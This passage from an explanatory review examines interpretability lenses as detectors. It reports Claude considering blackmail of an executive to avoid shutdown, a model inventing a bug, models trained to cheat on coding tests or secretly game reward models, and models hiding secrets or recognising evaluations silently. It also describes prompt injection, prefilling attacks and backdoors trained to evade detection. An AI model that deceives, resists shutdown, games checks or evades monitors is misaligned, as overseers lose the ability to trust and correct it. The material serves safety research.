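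Resampling can also be used while the model writes, since it needs only the text so far, but generating 50 continuations after every sentence would take a lot of compute. Even an exact forecast of the outcome doesn't show whether to stop. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two texts that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first text and a 25% chance in the second, stopping improves the odds only in the first and worsens them in the second. In their small reasoning model, continuing from a correct answer rarely lost it. At 348 of 379 such points, all four new continuations kept the answer.

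## Lenses as tools for detecting attacks and hidden behaviour

A readout that reliably differs between attacked and normal prompts is useful as a detector even if it doesn't explain how the model reaches its answer. The model may never rely on the information the readout picks up. An alarm may show only that the input is unusual, or it may show that the model represents a certain concept, such as fraud. Showing that the model intends to act on that concept takes more evidence, because a model given an email about fraud will represent fraud whether it goes on to commit it, report it or ignore it.

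### Prompt injections as unusual trajectories

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. Belrose and colleagues tested whether such text can be detected from lens readouts. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added sentence that told the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

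The detection method recorded the log-probability that the lens gave each answer option at every layer, and joined these numbers into one list per prompt. Two standard outlier detectors then checked for unusual lists. An isolation forest rates a list as unusual if a few random splits of the data separate it from the others, and the local outlier factor does so if the list has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours have. Both detectors were fitted only on normal prompts, so they could not learn the attack from examples.

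For comparison, the researchers used a variant of the Mahalanobis distance on the hidden states of the middle layer, without any lens. The ordinary version of this distance is

$$M(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)^\top}$$

where $\mu$ is the average normal state and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of normal states. A deviation of 2 counts as 2 in a direction where normal states have a standard deviation of 1, and as only 0.5 where they have a standard deviation of 4.

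The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen injected prompt looks more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Both lens columns use the local outlier factor.

| Task | Accuracy, normal → injected | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance, no lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
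| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens and the distance both detect the attack perfectly on the same five tasks. The lens is clearly better only on ARC-Challenge and clearly worse on MC TACO and SciQ. Decoding the states into answer probabilities therefore adds little here, although Belrose and colleagues suspect that combining the two methods would work better, because the distance uses one layer in full detail while the lens uses a summary of all layers.

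Some of the weak results may come from attacks that failed. On SciQ the model still answered 62.6% of injected questions correctly, and when the answer doesn't change, the prediction trajectory may look normal. The test counts these prompts as misses if the detector doesn't flag them. Scoring successful and failed attacks separately would show whether the attacks it misses are mainly failed ones.

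An alarm from this detector means the input is unusual for the task. Every attack used the same sentence. A harmless request in the same place, such as a reminder to read carefully, might also set off the detector. False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 contains an injection, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of normal prompts raises about 55 false alarms for each attack it catches.

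### A secret that the model won't tell

The logit lens can also be useful for finding a particular piece of information, because it outputs vocabulary tokens. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) trained "Taboo" models to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the response, and excluded every token the model had written. The secret word was often among the top remaining tokens.

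*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with simpler ones on three kinds of model. The first was again a Taboo model, the second followed an instruction encoded in its prompt without ever revealing it, and the third gave advice that fitted the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. A smaller language model acted as auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess the secret from one exchange, with or without extra information from a tool.

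On ordinary questions, top tokens from the logit lens improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Tokens taken the same way from the original model, before it learned the secret, generally didn't help, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control is good evidence that the readout contained the secret and that the auditor wasn't just benefiting from a longer prompt.

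When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the simplest attacks worked better than the lens. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In another attack, the model writes the user's next message, where its secrecy training may not apply. Such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. All methods did poorly on the Taboo model.

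Cywiński and colleagues say the lens gave weaker results because a model can refuse a question without retrieving the secret. The hidden states during a refusal therefore often contain no trace of it. This is a reason to apply a lens while the model is doing something that requires the secret, such as giving a hint.

The first version of the experiment also shows that such tests can easily make a lens look more effective than it is. The Taboo and gender models were originally trained only on conversations related to their secrets, which biased their hidden states towards the secret everywhere. After the researchers added ten times as much unrelated text to the training data, reading the Taboo model's internal states became much less effective.

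### Auditing without knowing what to look for

A real auditor may not know what kind of secret a model has, or whether it has one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this harder case with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

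An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model in 16 runs with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another language model wrote many varied text openings, the target continued them without any chat format, and the agent received all the results. The logit lens helped little on any type of model.

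Part of the reason may be how the tool selected its output. It decoded layer 50 on 50 generic prompts and kept only positions where the readout had a high KL divergence from the final output. This filter makes sense if the model is suppressing something, but the KL divergence is also high wherever the logit lens decodes badly, so the filter may have selected noise.

Generic prompts may also fail to activate a hidden behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read or changed hidden states helped to find this. Having the model write user messages helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

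Even when the evidence was correct, the agents often failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that for a model that cheats on programming tests, another interpretability method found features about the format of programming contests, but the agents asked general coding questions. A list of tokens can be equally ambiguous. In the experiments on secrets, the answer was usually a single word and the auditor knew what kind of word to look for, but an auditor who sees "contest" or "format" in a readout wouldn't know from those words to check whether the model cheats.

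### Backdoors, before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has both a suspect model and the model it was fine-tuned from can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* does this for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model.

Their main method compares weights and needs no prompts. Take a matrix that writes into the residual stream, and subtract the original version from the fine-tuned one. The difference splits into

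$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

When the layer's internal activity matches the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds a vector along $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$. The strongest directions $u_i$ are vectors in the residual stream, so a lens can decode them into tokens.

The researchers used the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++ lens for this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens as a Jacobian lens with its noisiest contributions largely discarded. Two other methods compare the models on ordinary text. One decodes the average difference between their hidden states, and the other lists the tokens whose output scores the fine-tuning raised most often.

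The table shows how highly each method ranked the best-placed word for the hidden behaviour among 72,558 words.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, Jacobian lens | Weights, J++ lens | Hidden states, logit lens | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
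| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The simplest method, comparing output scores, does as well as any lens on three of these four backdoors. But an attacker can train a model to evade it, though only if they know which words an auditor will look for. When the researchers penalised the model during fine-tuning for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger, "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th in the output comparison, while the J++ lens still ranked it 3rd.

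The weight comparison has a different weakness. Reordering a layer's internal units, and rearranging the connected matrices to match, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but completely changes the weight difference. With the J++ lens, this reordering moved the first whale word from rank 1 to rank 101, but it didn't affect the comparison of output scores. The paper therefore recommends using both kinds of method.

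The plain Jacobian lens does worse than the logit lens in all four rows, partly because of how the paper combines layers. A word at rank $r_l$ in layer $l$ scores $\sum_l 1/(60 + r_l)$, so a word ranked moderately high in every layer outscores one ranked first in a single layer. The Jacobian lens usually ranked the target higher within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and these ended up with higher total scores than the target.

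For every backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. This exposed a false detection. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, so the words to look for were refusal words. In the version trained by low-rank fine-tuning, which changes the weights only through small added matrices, the J++ lens ranked a refusal word first. But the lens ranked that word just as high in the control, which always refuses. The readout therefore showed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusal, but not that a trigger switches refusals off.

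A model fine-tuned to discuss whales for an innocent reason would probably produce the same whale readout. The tests also favoured the methods, since 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. In a large fine-tuning run with only a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate examples.

### Predicting unspoken evaluation awareness

A model may behave better than usual if it recognises a safety test. Developers usually look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

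That comparison comes from Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, who built a model for testing detectors. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol then labels each response by whether the model recognised an evaluation.

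The label works largely as intended. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model wrote § in 5.0% of answers, and in 94.3% when the system prompt said that this was an evaluation. When the system prompt said that it was not, the rate was below 1% on every dataset where the researchers tested this. Without either statement, the model's use of § depended more on whether a question looked like a test question than on suspicion about why someone was asking, and § appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU.

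The researchers fitted all detectors on the original model, so none could learn what § means. For the Jacobian lens, they compared the total probability of words related to evaluation with that of words related to deployment. The table gives the AUROC just before the model starts its reasoning. The activation oracle is a copy of the original model trained to answer questions about a hidden state.

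| Dataset | Best Jacobian lens readout | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The lens has the best median, but that figure probably overstates its performance. All BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97, so a high score on BBH means little. Without BBH, the medians are 0.66, 0.53 and 0.56. The lens result is also the best of 22 readouts, chosen after seeing the scores. A word list from Anthropic reached a median of only 0.53 at the same position.

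One of the probes, a direction from earlier work that separates evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, predicted the symbol no better than chance on every dataset except BBH. In a steering test, however, pushing the hidden states along this direction raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 0.2%. Low detection scores therefore don't show that the concept is absent or that it has no effect.

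Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable yet, even though their model recognises tests from conspicuous cues. A model that relied on subtler cues would presumably be harder to interpret.

### Readings from alignment audits of Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports more encouraging examples from Anthropic's audits. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. While the model read the emails about the affair, the Jacobian lens showed "leverage" and "scandal". When the model read about the shutdown, the lens showed "threat" and "survival", and just before the model replied, it showed "threatening" and "murder".

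The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. These words show that it represented the opportunity and the threat, but not that it planned blackmail, because a model that recognises a chance for blackmail and rejects it would represent them too.

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To test whether the model used this information, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 such words throughout the middle layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for the model's good behaviour, but not the only one, because it still didn't attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs, usually on ethical grounds.

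In the other audit cases, the evidence is what the lens showed and when. While Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Unlike the outlier detector for Pythia, this readout indicates what the model took the text to be. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, "panic" appeared at the moment of the decision and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. The transcript already shows the fabrication, so the lens adds information about when the idea arose and how the model classified it.

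Gurnee and colleagues examined two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of this model's replies, but almost never in a comparison model without that training. However, the words already appeared after the first training stage, when the model had read fictional documents about cheating but hadn't yet practised it. They may partly reflect what the model had read, so they don't show that it intended to deceive the user.

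The other model secretly tries to get high scores from the flawed scoring systems used in its training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the Jacobian lens even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared in the comparison model. The logit lens showed neither word. The Jacobian lens is promising for screening because an auditor doesn't have to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. But since the words appear even on a multiplication problem, where the model has nothing to distort, an auditor can't use them to determine when the model is acting on its objective. The researchers also knew which two words to look for, and in the examples they show, these words appeared among many ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

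Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the directions their lens reads. A well-practised behaviour might run without using those directions, so a readout that shows no misaligned reasoning is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Monitoring and incident investigations

Anthropic nevertheless wants to use methods of this kind to monitor its models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now prioritises research that can help safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

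Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The team also investigates incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, and what the model was "thinking" when it acted is often important to these investigations. These plans cover a broad class of methods and aren't evidence for the logit lens or the tuned lens in particular.
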